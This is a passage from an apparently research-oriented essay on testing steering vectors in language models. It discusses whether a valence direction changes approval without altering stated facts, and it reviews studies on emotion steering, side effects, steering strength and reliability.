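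The story states Arthur's income and spending, so the model can look up the answers to the middle two questions even if the vector has changed how it describes him. Those questions mostly test whether steering has confused the model. The last question is more informative because the story doesn't say how much Arthur gives away. If the vector partly represents consideration for others, it should raise the model's estimate of that amount.

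The questions need a balance of "yes" and "no" as correct answers. A valence direction may make a model say "yes" more often whatever the question, since "yes" is a rather positive word. Adding the vector only while the model reads the story, not while it answers, would reduce this problem.

The estimate for the £100 may also rise even if the vector carries only approval. People tend to assume that somebody they approve of has other good qualities, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. To measure this effect, the experimenter can leave the model unsteered and change the story so that the shopkeeper openly admires Arthur's way with money. Suppose the estimate rises from £10 to £20 with the changed story, and from £10 to £40 with the original story and the vector. The extra £20 would suggest that the vector also carries descriptive residue.

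Studies of emotion steering give some idea of how well steering preserves facts. In *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used vectors based on emotional and neutral descriptions of the same events to steer a Qwen model towards the right emotion when describing a stored experience. Steering raised the share of responses with the right emotion from 23% to 40%. A second model estimated how well each response supported the original text, and the average estimate hardly changed (0.353 without steering and 0.349 with it).

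This may hide some damage to the facts. The original text also contained the emotion, so getting the emotion right more often should have raised the second score. Naming the emotion in the prompt did raise it, to 0.382, although only 29% of those responses had the right emotion. Asking about approval and facts separately would avoid this ambiguity.

In a more direct test, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) had a model answer factual questions while its emotion was steered. The model answered 100% correctly when steered towards joy, 81% towards sadness and 78% towards disgust. Some errors mixed the fact with the emotion, such as "Alexander Bonniweeper" for Alexander Graham Bell. Steering from "thrifty" to "stingy" might likewise do more damage than the reverse, so an experimenter should test both directions.

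Other researchers have measured the overall similarity between steered and unsteered text, as in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026). This measure is too coarse for emotive conjugations, because "Arthur is thrifty" and "Arthur is generous" may be about equally similar to "Arthur is stingy", but only the first keeps the description.

### Side effects

Ong and colleagues' results give a reason to ask these questions even if the valence direction seems to change only valence. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or giving short answers, and had another model score the results for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant.

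The cosine between two vectors poorly predicted these side effects, explaining at most 19% of their variation. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever vector is used to steer, while the side effects often differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A small cosine between the valence direction and a vector for spending on others is therefore only weak evidence that steering along valence won't change such spending, so the experimenter still has to steer the model and ask how much Arthur gives away.

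In many of the side effects, the model either elaborated more or became terser. A steered model might mention more of Arthur's good deeds just because it writes more about him. Fixed questions with short answers are therefore a safer test than counting the facts in a free description.

The direction of an unwanted change also matters. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for steering, originally measured side effects by squaring them, which treats improvements and harms alike. When *SteeringSafety* (2025) separated the two, harmful changes accounted for 84% of the total. For Arthur, a change from £10 to £40 suggests that the vector contains generosity, while a change from £10 to nothing suggests the opposite.

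### Strength and reliability

A vector that is too strong can destroy the text altogether. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct along the direction between anger and joy while it responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people who didn't know how the researchers had steered each sentence rated 80 of them from 1 to 10:

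| Steered towards | Emotional tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence (10 = natural prose) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

Steering towards anger produced a very angry tone, but the output was mostly garbled, and about 40% of the recognisable words were swear words. Choi and Weber used the same strength in both directions and didn't tune it, so weaker steering towards anger might have produced readable sentences.

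They also tried to steer towards anger by way of neutral text, in case the direct route took the model through activations it never normally has. The share of recognisable English words rose from 46% to 53%, but the raters found the sentences no more coherent. Anger is different from disapproval, which people can express calmly, but the experiment is still a good reason to record coherence along with evaluation.

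*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) also found that human ratings of comprehensibility depended heavily on steering strength. One sensible proposal is to use the largest strength at which the model still correctly answers nearly all the questions about stated facts. The experimenter should choose this strength on separate stories and keep it fixed for the test.

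Even at a good strength, steering can make the intended output less likely for some inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested average difference vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set. The probability of "thrifty" could likewise rise on average while falling in many stories, so an experimenter should also report the number of stories in which it fell.

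Steering worked better for sets in which the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Measuring the agreement between word pairs before steering should therefore help an experimenter predict whether a valence direction will work. If approval of thrift and approval of firmness point in quite different directions, their average will probably be unreliable for both.

Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. Some pairs of these vectors were almost at right angles, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. So if a vector turned "stingy" into "thrifty", that wouldn't establish that it is the model's own representation of approval, because a quite different vector might have the same effect.

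A failure to steer is just as hard to interpret. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Two groups of activations can overlap heavily along the line between their averages and still be easy to separate in another direction. If a valence direction fails, the experimenter should train a classifier on the activations for words of praise and blame before concluding that the model doesn't represent the difference.
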